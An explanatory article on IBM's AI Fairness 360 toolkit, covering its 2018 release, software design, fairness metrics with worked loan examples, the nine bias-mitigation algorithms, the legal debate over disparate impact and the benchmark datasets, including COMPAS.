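# IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit: its 2018 release, design and contents

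## The 2018 release, the software pipeline and the fairness metrics

AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, is an open-source Python package that measures unfair differences between groups in the decisions of machine-learning models and offers algorithms to reduce them. A bank whose model learns from past loan decisions could use it to compare approval rates for women and men, and then alter the data, the training or the predictions to narrow the gap. IBM Research wrote the package and released it on September 19, 2018. *IBM releases open-source developer toolkit to identify bias in AI algorithms* (Blackman, 2018) reported the launch that day, and IBM's own announcement has the same date (IBM, 2018). In July 2020, IBM moved the project to LF AI, a part of the Linux Foundation.

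### The release and its aims

The fullest account of the first version is *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, October 2018), a paper by 18 authors at IBM laboratories in Yorktown Heights, New Delhi and Bangalore. They wanted to deepen understanding of fairness metrics and mitigation techniques, give researchers and companies a common platform for sharing and benchmarking algorithms, and help those algorithms move from research into industrial use. They chose the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use. IBM Research's launch post, *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, describes the toolkit as a summer project.

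Bellamy and colleagues count 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms in this first version. TOP500's *IBM Introduces Software to Alleviate AI Bias*, a news report from the following week, puts the number of fairness metrics at 30. The two figures probably count different things. The 71 are all the metrics that the toolkit's test suite computes, including ordinary accuracy measures as well as fairness measures. Many are variants of one another, since the software offers the same error rate as a plain rate, as a difference between groups and as a ratio.

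According to the AIF360 paper, most earlier open-source tools, including Fairness Measures, FairML, FairTest, Themis and Aequitas, could detect bias but not reduce it. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, had a website for uploading data and a "fairness tree" to help users pick a metric, but its license ruled out commercial use. Themis-ML and Fairness Comparison did offer mitigation. Themis-ML had a few metrics and some algorithms, though its code covered only a subset of the methods in its own paper. Fairness Comparison was more extensive, but its developers wrote it mainly as a test-bed for comparing algorithms. The AIF360 paper claims that the toolkit was the first to combine metrics, mitigation, explanations of the metrics and industrial usability in one open-source package.

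That is a claim by developers about their competitors, but it is specific enough to check. IBM's press release was less precise. In the copy TweakTown published as *IBM Takes Major Step in Breaking Open the Black Box of AI*, the company wrote that rival open-source tools only looked for bias in training data. The paper's description of Themis-ML and Fairness Comparison contradicts this.

### Terms and classes

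In AI Fairness 360, the *favorable label* is the outcome that benefits the person, such as getting a loan or a job. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that divides people into groups to be compared for fairness. The *privileged group* has historically had a systematic advantage, and the *unprivileged group* is the group compared with it. The user has to specify both groups, and swapping them reverses the sign of every group difference. *Group fairness* means similar treatment or outcomes for groups that differ in a protected attribute, and *individual fairness* means similar treatment or outcomes for similar individuals.

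Data moves through the software as a series of Dataset objects. Each one holds the features (the facts about each person that a model can use), the labels and the protected attributes. Raw files rarely arrive in this form, so the user has to specify what each column holds, which label value is favorable, which attribute values are privileged and which text categories to convert to numbers. True labels, model predictions, training data and test data all share the same format, so the output of one step can serve as the input to the next.

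A Metric object can compare the labels of the two groups in one of these Datasets. If it is given one Dataset with the true labels and another with a model's predictions, it can also compare the model's errors for the two groups. A separate metric class measures how much an algorithm has changed each person's record.

An Explainer then reports the result. The text version prints a short sentence containing the number. The JSON version, which other programs can read, adds a description of the metric, its ideal value and the underlying counts. According to the AIF360 documentation, the explainer raises an error if the user asks for a metric that does not apply, such as a true positive rate when there are no predictions. Bellamy and colleagues believed theirs was the first fairness toolkit to stress explanation, but they shipped only basic reporting. They also outlined a method for finding where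 a disparity is worst, for instance among 17- to 27-year-olds within the younger group in a German credit dataset, but left it for possible future releases.

The last kind of object, the Transformer, takes a Dataset and returns a new, modified one. All nine mitigation algorithms are Transformers, whether they change the training data (pre-processing), the learning procedure (in-processing) or the finished model's predictions (post-processing). Their commands follow those of scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. The "fit" command learns from data, and "transform" or "predict" applies what the algorithm has learned. Each new Dataset includes a pointer to its predecessor and details of the algorithm that produced it, so a user can trace the changes.

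The paper illustrates these steps with the Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The user loads the data and sets aside 70% of it, or 31,655 records, for training. A Metric object shows that the share of high earners in the training data is 0.1974 lower among women than among men. The user then applies the reweighing Transformer, which gives records different weights, and the difference falls to almost zero. On the test records, the same Transformer shrinks the difference from -0.2021 to -0.0119. The user has not yet trained a model, so these figures describe the data, not predictions.

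The developers also wanted outsiders to be able to add algorithms easily. Within days of the launch, a fairness researcher offered his group's algorithm, and he later told the team that the work had not taken long. The developers were encouraged but acknowledged that they could not generalize from one user.

### The metrics and a worked example

Suppose that 100 people have applied for loans, 60 from the privileged group and 40 from the unprivileged group. In the historical data, 36 of the privileged applicants and 12 of the unprivileged applicants have favorable labels. Writing Y = 1 for a favorable label, the two simplest metrics are:

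Statistical parity difference = P(Y = 1 | unprivileged) − P(Y = 1 | privileged) = 0.30 − 0.60 = -0.30

Disparate impact = P(Y = 1 | unprivileged) / P(Y = 1 | privileged) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5

A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 indicates parity, and lower values mean the privileged group does better. Both metrics require only a labeled dataset, though users can also compute them on a model's predictions.

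Now suppose that someone trains a classifier on such data and it decides these 100 cases as follows.

| Label and decision | Privileged (60) | Unprivileged (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable label, approved | 27 | 6 |
| Favorable label, rejected | 9 | 6 |
| Unfavorable label, approved | 6 | 7 |
| Unfavorable label, rejected | 18 | 21 |

The classifier approves 33 of the 60 privileged applicants (55%) and 13 of the 40 unprivileged ones (32.5%). The statistical parity difference of its predictions is -0.225 and the disparate impact is about 0.59, both somewhat closer to parity than in the labels.

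Unlike these two metrics, the next two depend on whether the decisions were correct, so they need both the predictions and the true labels. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with favorable labels whom the classifier approves. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with unfavorable labels whom it approves.

Equal opportunity difference = TPR(unprivileged) − TPR(privileged) = 6/12 − 27/36 = -0.25

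Average odds difference = ½ × ((FPR(unprivileged) − FPR(privileged)) + (TPR(unprivileged) − TPR(privileged))) = ½ × (0 − 0.25) = -0.125

The false positive rates are equal, at 6/24 and 7/28, so the first term is zero and the average is half of the equal opportunity difference. Among applicants with a favorable label, unprivileged applicants have a 50% chance of approval and privileged applicants have a 75% chance. Someone who looked only at the average could underestimate this gap.

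The average can mislead more badly when the two differences have opposite signs. If the classifier in the example approved 14 of the 28 unprivileged applicants with unfavorable labels instead of 7, the false positive rate difference would be +0.25 and the true positive rate difference would remain -0.25. The average odds difference would then be exactly 0, even though the classifier would have higher false positive and false negative rates for the unprivileged group. The early AIF360 documentation states that a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds", which is not true here. The same documentation lists a version that averages the absolute differences, so they can't cancel out. It gives 0.25 in this case. The current AIF360 documentation adds a metric that reports the larger of the two absolute differences. This metric would also give 0.25 in the original example, where the absolute average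 is 0.125.

Consistency is a measure of individual fairness. It asks whether people with similar features have similar labels:

Consistency = 1 − the average, over all people, of |own label − mean label of the nearest neighbors|

The metric uses five neighbors by default, and a value of 1 means that everyone's label matches those of their neighbors. It needs each person's features and label, so the counts in the loan example are not enough to compute it. It does not need predictions, but a user can apply it to them by putting them in place of the labels.

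The early documentation mistakenly printed this formula with the sum of the neighbors' labels instead of their mean. With the sum, a person with label 1 whose five neighbors all have label 1 would add |1 − 5| = 4 to the total, although the labels agree perfectly. The AIF360 source code uses the mean, and a later documentation page prints the formula correctly. The code also looks for each person's neighbors in a table that includes that person, so people normally count among their own five neighbors, which raises the score slightly. A more basic weakness is that consistency ignores groups. If the unprivileged applicants all live in one district and a lender rejects everyone there, neighbors get the same label and consistency can be high.

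The generalized entropy index comes from economics, where researchers use it to measure inequality of income. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, replaced income with the "benefit" that each person gets from a prediction:

b = predicted label − true label + 1

A person whom the classifier wrongly approves has a benefit of 2, a person with a correct decision has 1, and a person whom it wrongly rejects has 0. With n people and a mean benefit of μ, the index is:

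GE(α) = 1/(n α (α − 1)) × Σ ((b/μ)^α − 1), for α other than 0 or 1

The number α sets how much weight differences in different parts of the distribution receive, and the toolkit's default is 2. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the Theil index takes its place:

Theil index = (1/n) × Σ (b/μ) ln(b/μ)

An index of zero means that everyone has the same benefit. In the loan example, 15 people have a benefit of 0, 72 have 1 and 13 have 2, so the mean is 0.98. The generalized entropy index is then about 0.146 and the Theil index about 0.204.

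This index is attractive because it splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Speicher and colleagues used the split to show that reducing only the between-group part can increase the within-group part by more, which raises overall unfairness. In the loan example, the between-group part is only about 0.0007, or half a percent of the total. The mean benefit is slightly higher for the unprivileged group, at 1.025 against 0.95, despite an equal opportunity difference of -0.25. This is because the classifier wrongly approves 7 unprivileged applicants and wrongly rejects 6, and these errors nearly offset each other in the group's mean.

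The calculation also assumes, as Speicher and colleagues state, that the true label is what the person deserves. If past loan officers gave unprivileged applicants too few favorable labels, neither the index nor the equal opportunity difference will show it. Statistical parity difference does show a gap in favorable labels, but not whether the gap comes from prejudice or from a real difference in ability to repay.

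### Why a model cannot usually satisfy every definition

Metrics that disagree are not always a sign of a badly built model. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that some reasonable definitions of fairness conflict in almost all realistic cases. They considered models that give each person a probability, and three conditions on those scores:

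- Calibration within groups: among people in a group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% really do have the outcome in question.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or if the outcome is equally common in both groups. A little algebra shows why. Let p be the share of a group that has the outcome, s the average score of those people and r the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p:

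p × s + (1 − p) × r = p

Rearranging gives (1 − p) × r = p × (1 − s). The balance conditions require s and r to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when r = 0 and s = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, so requiring only near-equality does not remove the problem.

The same tension appears with yes-or-no decisions. If the loan classifier were improved to approve 9 of the 12 unprivileged applicants with favorable labels, both groups would have a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%, so the equal opportunity and average odds differences would both be 0. But the classifier would approve 55% of privileged applicants and 40% of unprivileged ones, a statistical parity difference of -0.15. Approval would also be a less reliable sign of a favorable label for unprivileged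 applicants, since about 56% of those approved would have one, compared with about 82% of approved privileged applicants.

This was the core of a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica objected that its errors affected Black and white defendants differently, while its supporters replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the two sides were appealing to different conditions. Bellamy and colleagues cite the theorem early in their paper and argue that the toolkit needs many metrics because no single one suits every context. Users therefore have to decide which kind of unfairness matters most in their case.

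### The legal meaning of disparate impact

One of the toolkit's metrics, a ratio of two rates, is called "disparate impact", which was already a term in US law for discrimination in which a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that a ratio cannot establish this kind of discrimination, and that using the legal term for it invites people to think it can.

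A legal case, as they describe it, begins with choosing a relevant comparison population. For example, a test of whether a fire department discriminates against women when hiring for Brooklyn could compare its firefighters with the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Courts have rejected some claims because the population was too broad. The plaintiff then needs a suitable statistical test and evidence that the practice caused the disparity. Even then, the defendant can argue business necessity, for example by showing that no less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. AIF360's ratio includes none of these steps. It treats whatever rows are in the dataset as the population and doesn't test for significance. If 3 of 5 privileged applicants and 3 of 10 unprivileged applicants succeed, the ratio is 0.5, as in the loan example, but 15 people are far too few to rule out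 chance.

Computer scientists took the ratio from the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US employment agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, a later version of the paper, traced the rule to California guidance from 1972. They found no official reason for the 80% figure, only one participant's account that it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The agencies called it a rule of thumb that was "not intended as a legal definition". *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* reaches the same conclusion and adds that the rule can flag harmless practices and miss harmful ones.

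The ratio is still a valid description of the data. The objection is to its name and the 80% threshold, both of which AIF360 uses. Watkins and Chen found the threshold in its web demonstration and in a tutorial on medical spending, which treats ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as typically desirable. Fairlearn, a similar toolkit from Microsoft, calls the same quantity the selection rate ratio and suggests no threshold. Watkins and Chen describe a data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn, looked in AIF360 instead and applied the four-fifths rule.

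## The nine bias mitigation algorithms

AIF360's metrics measure the gap between groups, and its nine mitigation algorithms are designed to reduce it. Simply deleting the protected attribute from the data often fails to do this because other features reveal much of the same information. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a decision tree on US census data to predict who had a high income. The share predicted to have a high income was 16.48 percentage points higher among men than among women. When they deleted the sex column, the gap was 16.65 points.

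### Three points of intervention

Bellamy and colleagues group the algorithms by what the user is able to change:

| Stage | What the user can change | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | The training data | Reweighing, optimized pre-processing, learning fair representations, disparate impact remover |
| In-processing | The learning procedure | Adversarial debiasing, prejudice remover |
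| Post-processing | Only the finished model's predictions | Reject option classification, equalized odds post-processing, calibrated equalized odds post-processing |

A bank that buys a model and cannot retrain it can use only the post-processing algorithms. All three require each person's group and a sample of people whose true labels the bank knows. Two of them, reject option classification and calibrated equalized odds, also require the model's scores (its estimated probabilities of a favorable label), so they don't work with a model that only outputs yes or no.

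In *AI Fairness*, an IBM guide to the toolkit, Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020) call pre-processing the best time to intervene, because most bias comes from the data. But they warn that it is hard to produce a dataset that is both accurate and unbiased, and that training a model on altered data can violate anti-discrimination law.

Parity at any stage reduces accuracy if favorable labels are more common in one group. Kamiran and Calders calculated the minimum loss for a classifier that starts out predicting every label correctly. It equals the reduction in the statistical parity difference multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. In the previous section's example of 100 loan applicants, the smaller group makes up 40% and the gap in labels is 30 points. Closing the gap lowers accuracy by 12 points, because the classifier has to approve 12 unprivileged applicants whose labels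 are unfavorable. If the bank cannot make more loans in total, the loss rises to 14.4 points. These approvals and rejections count as errors only if the labels are right, and Kamiran and Calders accept that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process.

### Reweighing

Reweighing keeps every feature and label and changes how much each record counts in training. If group and label were independent, the share of people with a given combination of the two would be P(group) × P(label). Kamiran and Calders divide this expected share by the actual share to get the weight:

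w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

In the loan example, 60% of applicants are privileged and 48% have favorable labels, so the formula gives these weights:

| Group and label | Actual share | Expected share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, favorable | 0.36 | 0.288 | 0.8 |
| Privileged, unfavorable | 0.24 | 0.312 | 1.3 |
| Unprivileged, favorable | 0.12 | 0.192 | 1.6 |
| Unprivileged, unfavorable | 0.28 | 0.208 | about 0.743 |

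The 36 privileged applicants with favorable labels now count as 28.8 out of 60, and the 12 unprivileged ones count as 19.2 out of 40. Both groups have a weighted favorable rate of 0.48, so the statistical parity difference of the training data is zero.

AIF360 computes these four weights directly, with no settings to tune, but the learning method has to accept weights. For methods that don't, Kamiran and Calders proposed sampling, which duplicates some records and drops others to reach the expected shares. They also proposed "massaging", which changes labels. In the loan example, it would change eight unprivileged applicants' labels to favorable and eight privileged applicants' labels to unfavorable. Neither technique is among AIF360's original nine algorithms.

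Equalizing the training data does not guarantee equal predictions. Kamiran and Calders claim only that fairer predictions are "likely". The weights remove the link between group and label, but a model can still use a feature that predicts the label and may be more common in one group. Suppose 45 of the 60 privileged applicants have high incomes, 33 of them with favorable labels, and 10 of the 40 unprivileged applicants have high incomes, 8 of them with favorable labels. After reweighing, favorable labels make up about 70% of the weight among high earners and 20% among everyone else. A classifier that uses only income would therefore approve all the high earners and no one else, which means 75% of privileged applicants and 25% of unprivileged ones. It would make the same decisions without the weights.

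Small groups are also a problem. If only one of the 40 unprivileged applicants had a favorable label, that person would get a weight of 14.8, and the model would depend heavily on one record. If none of the 40 had a favorable label, no weight could balance the data.

### Other ways to change the training data

Optimized pre-processing, which Calmon and colleagues published in 2017, makes random edits to features and labels. An optimization program chooses the probabilities of the edits. It keeps the overall data as close as possible to the original while limiting both the gap between groups and the change to any one person's record. The user must supply a function that defines how serious each change is. In Mahoney and colleagues' example, which uses the Adult income dataset, the gap in favorable labels between white and non-white people shrank from -0.105 to -0.051. Because the program works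 with combinations of feature values, which multiply quickly, it is practical only with a few features in broad categories, and the example uses a version of the dataset that sorts some continuous features into categories.

Zemel and colleagues proposed learning fair representations in 2013. Their algorithm replaces each record with a new set of numbers that describe how closely the person matches each of several "prototypes", or typical points in the data. It chooses the prototypes to minimize a weighted sum:

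A_x × (error in reconstructing the features) + A_y × (error in predicting the label) + A_z × (difference between the groups' average matches)

The user sets the number of prototypes and the three weights. The new numbers are hard to interpret, so a lender could struggle to explain a decision to an applicant. When the change to the data must be transparent, Mahoney and colleagues recommend optimized pre-processing or the disparate impact remover instead.

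The disparate impact remover, from a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, edits features so that their distributions match across groups. If the median income is $60,000 in one group and $40,000 in the other, a full repair gives both groups the same median recorded income and keeps everyone's rank within their own group. *Package ‘aif360’* (De Queiroz, Ronaghan and Swaminathan, 2020), the manual for the toolkit's R version, describes a repair level that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair). The algorithm handles one protected attribute at a time. It doesn't change the labels, so any gap between groups in past decisions remains in the training data. New applicants' features need the same repair, so a lender using the algorithm has to know each applicant's group.

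### Prejudice remover and adversarial debiasing

The two in-processing algorithms change what the model minimizes during training. Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover, from 2012, adds a penalty to a logistic regression model, a standard method for estimating probabilities:

prediction loss + η × (statistical dependence between the prediction and the protected attribute)

The default for η is 1.0, and higher values put more weight on fairness. But η does not set a target for any of the toolkit's metrics, so users have to try several values and measure the results. They also have to use the algorithm's own type of model.

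Adversarial debiasing, described by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trains two models together, a predictor and an adversary. The predictor estimates the label from a person's features, and the adversary estimates the protected attribute from the predictor's output. Their losses, L_P and L_A, measure their respective errors. If the output does not help even a very good adversary, it contains no usable information about the protected attribute.

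At each step, the adversary adjusts its own weights to reduce L_A. The predictor adjusts its weights by moving in the opposite direction to:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how fast a loss rises as each of the predictor's weights increases. The first term makes the predictions more accurate. The second term removes the part of the first that lies along the gradient of the adversary's loss, so that the predictor does not gain accuracy by making the adversary's task easier. The third term increases the adversary's loss, and α sets its strength.

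Suppose the predictor has two weights, with ∇L_P = (3, 1) and ∇L_A = (2, 0), and α is 0.1. The projection is (3, 0), so the full expression is (3, 1) − (3, 0) − (0.2, 0) = (−0.2, 1). Moving in the opposite direction raises the first weight slightly, which increases the adversary's loss, and lowers the second, which improves the predictions. Without the projection, the expression would be (2.8, 1), and the update would lower the first weight and reduce the adversary's loss, despite the third term.

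The method targets statistical parity if the adversary receives only the predictor's output. If the adversary also receives the true label, the target is equalized odds, meaning equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates in both groups. The adversary in AIF360 always receives the true label, although the toolkit's short description of the algorithm omits this. A user who wants statistical parity should probably choose another method.

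By default, AIF360's predictor is a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units. It trains for 50 passes through the data, in batches of 128 records, with α set to 0.1. The code accepts only one privileged and one unprivileged group.

Zhang and colleagues call training "often touchy" because the wrong settings can quickly make it diverge. In their test on the Adult data, they aimed for equalized odds, but their first models often ended up closer to statistical parity. They fixed this by increasing α with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the size of each step. AIF360 keeps α constant, so it doesn't apply this fix by default. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the method reaches its fairness target under certain conditions, including that both models converge and that the adversary's loss has a certain mathematical form, but they acknowledge that most neural networks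 don't meet these conditions.

### Reject option classification

Reject option classification, which Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed in 2012, changes only the decisions that a model is least sure about. The name comes from an older technique in which a model declines to decide uncertain cases and a human expert may review them, as the textbook chapter *Post-processing Algorithms* explains. AIF360's version has no human review and decides the uncertain cases according to the person's group.

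Let t be the score above which the model approves someone, and m a margin. The uncertain band is:

t − m < score ≤ t + m

Within the band, every unprivileged person gets the favorable outcome and every privileged person gets the unfavorable one. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6. An unprivileged loan applicant who scores 0.43 is then approved instead of refused, and a privileged applicant who scores 0.57 is refused instead of approved. Outcomes stay the same for unprivileged applicants above 0.5, privileged applicants below 0.5 and everyone outside the band. This is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.4 for unprivileged applicants and 0.6 for privileged ones.

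AIF360 searches for the best threshold and margin. By default it tries 100 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and 50 margins for each, or 5,000 combinations. It discards those whose fairness metric falls outside the range -0.05 to 0.05, then picks the one with the highest balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates. The user can choose statistical parity difference, average odds difference or equal opportunity difference as the metric. The bound applies only to the data used in the search, so the gap can be larger among new applicants.

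If no combination meets the bound, the code issues a warning and picks the one with the lowest value of the metric. This looks like a mistake, since it would pick -0.30 over -0.06, even though -0.06 is much closer to parity. It should rarely matter with the default settings, because a threshold that almost nobody passes usually leaves almost no gap.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Reject Option Classification* points out that the algorithm can't correct a biased prediction if the model is confident about it. The algorithm also depends on good estimates of uncertainty. If a model gives unprivileged applicants scores of 0.2 when they deserve 0.6, a margin of 0.1 won't help them.

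### Equalizing error rates after training

The other two post-processing algorithms focus on errors. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro showed how to adjust any finished predictor to satisfy equalized odds. AIF360 implements this as a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, with four unknowns: the share of approvals to keep and the share of rejections to overturn in each group. It then picks people at random to match those shares.

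In the loan example, only the true positive rates differ, at 75% for privileged applicants and 50% for unprivileged ones. Random switching cannot make the classifier better at telling good unprivileged applicants from bad ones. The best solution therefore makes the classifier worse for the privileged group, withdrawing about 12 of that group's 33 approvals and approving about 3 of its 27 rejected applicants. Both groups then have a true positive rate of about 50%, and no unprivileged applicant is better off. Two people with identical records can get different outcomes by chance.

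The code in AIF360 (2018) would not reach this solution. To calculate the error rates correctly, it should divide by each group's rate of favorable labels, but it divides by the group's share of the dataset. For the unprivileged applicants, it uses 0.4 instead of 0.3. As a result, it would cut the privileged group's true positive rate to 37.5%, below the other group's 50%.

Calibrated equalized odds post-processing, from a 2017 paper by Pleiss and colleagues, tries to keep scores calibrated within each group. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem rules out equalizing both kinds of error as well, so AIF360 users choose to equalize false positives, false negatives or, by default, a weighted combination of the two. The algorithm then randomly selects members of the group with the lower error on the chosen measure and replaces their scores with that group's overall rate of favorable labels, deliberately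 discarding information about them. This equalizes errors in the scores, but not necessarily in the decisions. In the loan example, the privileged group's overall rate is 0.6, so every privileged applicant given that score would be approved at the default threshold of 0.5, and the gap in approvals could grow.

### The objection to group-specific decisions

Reject option classification and both equalized odds methods use a person's group when making a decision. Kamiran and Calders argue that a classifier ideally should not do this, because it is contradictory to base decisions on a protected attribute when the aim is to stop decisions from depending on it. They also warn that an organization may be legally accountable for "reverse discrimination". The privileged applicant with a score of 0.57 could reasonably complain that someone with a score of 0.43 got a loan only because of their group.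 The law can forbid such distinctions even when they are statistically sound. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling in which the European Court of Justice barred insurers from charging women less than men, although men had more accidents.

One reply is that ignoring the group at this stage worsens the trade-off between accuracy and parity. Kamiran and Calders' own theoretical analysis supports this. They use classifiers with a separate threshold for each group as a benchmark, which methods without access to the group can approach but not beat because they have less information.

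A model that doesn't take group membership as an input may also use proxies for it to increase parity. If women in the data more often work part-time, the model can raise their approval rate by favoring part-time workers. This helps men who work part-time but not women who work full-time. A separate threshold for women would apply to all of them.

A model corrected during training can still use a person's group in its decisions. In a small simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on a protected attribute and a feature correlated with it. Without debiasing, both had a weight of about 0.7. Adversarial debiasing changed the feature's weight to 0.6 and the protected attribute's to -0.6. The negative weight cancelled the group's influence on the other feature, so the decision was still group-specific, though less visibly than with a pair of thresholds.

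These replies are convincing about accuracy and openness, but they do not address the legal objection. A lender that is barred from considering race or sex in individual decisions cannot use reject option classification, however well it performs. Reweighing is easier to defend legally because it uses group membership only during training, provided the lender also leaves the protected attribute out of the model's inputs.

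## The benchmark datasets and tests of the algorithms

Most of the early evidence on the nine algorithms comes from a few public datasets. The first release of AIF360 can load seven datasets: Adult Census Income, German Credit, COMPAS, Bank Marketing and three versions of the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US government survey of health care use and spending. The three versions cover different groups of households in 2015 and 2016. Bank Marketing covers a Portuguese bank's telephone sales campaigns.

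### The three test datasets

Bellamy and colleagues tested the algorithms on the first three datasets, where a model has the following tasks:

| Dataset | What a model predicts | Privileged groups | Records after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | Men; white people | 45,222 |
| German Credit | Whether a borrower is a good or bad credit risk | Men; older people | 1,000 |
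| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend within two years | Women; white people | 6,167 |

The favorable labels are high income, good credit and not reoffending. Women are the privileged group in COMPAS, presumably because fewer of them reoffend. Adult and COMPAS both put everyone who is not white into a single unprivileged group, so a user who keeps this setting can't see a gap between, say, Black and Asian people.

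The COMPAS records describe defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS tool scored in 2013 and 2014. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reports that the dataset links these scores to public criminal records by name and date of birth. The label in AIF360 is whether the defendant later reoffended, not the COMPAS score. A model trained on this dataset is therefore a new predictor of reoffending, and its metrics do not measure the fairness of COMPAS itself.

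### The dispute over COMPAS

The dataset comes from an investigation by ProPublica, a US nonprofit news organization. In May 2016 it published *Machine Bias*, an article about COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sold to courts. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, and the scores are grouped into low, medium and high risk. According to *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020), the investigation found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low risk.

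Northpointe replied that July with a paper subtitled *Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. Predictive parity means that people the tool rates as risky reoffend at the same rate in each group. ProPublica then published a technical response.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose 50 of the 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 30 of the 100 in a second group. A tool flags 60 people in the first group, of whom 36 reoffend, and 30 in the second, of whom 18 reoffend. Sixty percent of the flagged people reoffend in each group, so the tool has predictive parity. But it wrongly flags 24 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend (48%) and only 12 of the 70 in the second (17%). It also misses 28% of the reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second.

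AIF360 can compute the metrics used by both sides of the original debate, but its labels can confuse people who know that debate. The toolkit treats the favorable label as the positive one, so a defendant whom a model wrongly flags as a future offender is a false negative in AIF360 but a false positive in ProPublica's analysis.

### The 2018 experiment

Bellamy and colleagues randomly split each dataset into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% test data, and repeated this 25 times. They trained models with and without each of the nine algorithms, using logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and neural networks. They chose the score threshold that gave the highest balanced accuracy on the validation data, then measured disparate impact, statistical parity difference, average odds difference and equal opportunity difference on the test data. The paper presents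 nearly all the results as charts of means and standard deviations, so they are easier to compare in words than in numbers.

"AI Fairness 360: An Extensible Toolkit for Detecting, Understanding, and Mitigating Unwanted Algorithmic Bias" reports results on the data before any model was trained. Reweighing and optimized pre-processing reduced the gap in favorable labels between groups in all three datasets. The improvement was smallest in German Credit, possibly because it is the smallest dataset. Measuring this gap is a weak test of reweighing, because the method sets its weights to remove the gap from the training data.

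On the Adult dataset, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing and optimized pre-processing both made predictions noticeably fairer without much loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also improved fairness considerably, but it reduced accuracy significantly. Bellamy and colleagues recommend the first two methods to users who can change the training data. For users who have only a finished model, they call reject option classification "a decent choice on average, although it is brittle".

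The two equalized odds methods did not significantly change accuracy or fairness. This may be partly because the 2018 code for equalized odds post-processing used the wrong rates, as the previous section explained, and because calibrated equalized odds balances errors in the scores, while the experiment measured the decisions.

The results for adversarial debiasing and the disparate impact remover are hard to compare with the rest. Both were tested on data processed differently from the others', so their models had different levels of fairness and accuracy even before mitigation.

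On COMPAS, the improvements were more mixed, but reweighing and reject option classification still did well. German Credit had by far the most uncertain results. Its test sets contained only 300 people, compared with about 1,850 for COMPAS and 13,600 for Adult. In a group of 90 people with a true approval rate of 70%, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 5 percentage points. Even on Adult, the fairness metrics varied much more between splits than accuracy did, so a single split could easily make an algorithm look better or worse than it is.

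Repeating the split 25 times was a sensible precaution, but all 25 splits used the same records. The error bars therefore measure how much the results depend on the split, not how well they would carry over to another bank or county. They also do not account for errors in the datasets, and later researchers found many such errors.

### Faults in Adult

Adult comes from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset. They regard the survey itself as high-quality, but they object to the $50,000 threshold above all, because it was very high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. The threshold was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

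A model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right about 89% of the time. This helps explain why a standard logistic regression model trained by Ding and colleagues was 85% accurate overall but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. The pattern is unusual because in many real applications, models are less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

"Retiring Adult" examined how much the Adult dataset's $50,000 income threshold matters. It rebuilt the dataset from census sources with the actual incomes and tested three types of mitigation at thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000, including learning fair representations and the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. Achieving statistical parity reduced accuracy significantly more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000.

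In the 2018 experiment, Bellamy and colleagues tested the Adult dataset only at an income threshold of $50,000. Reweighing reduced accuracy only slightly, perhaps partly because parity can be reached at that threshold with little loss of accuracy. Ding and colleagues did not test reweighing, so its effect on accuracy at other thresholds is uncertain.

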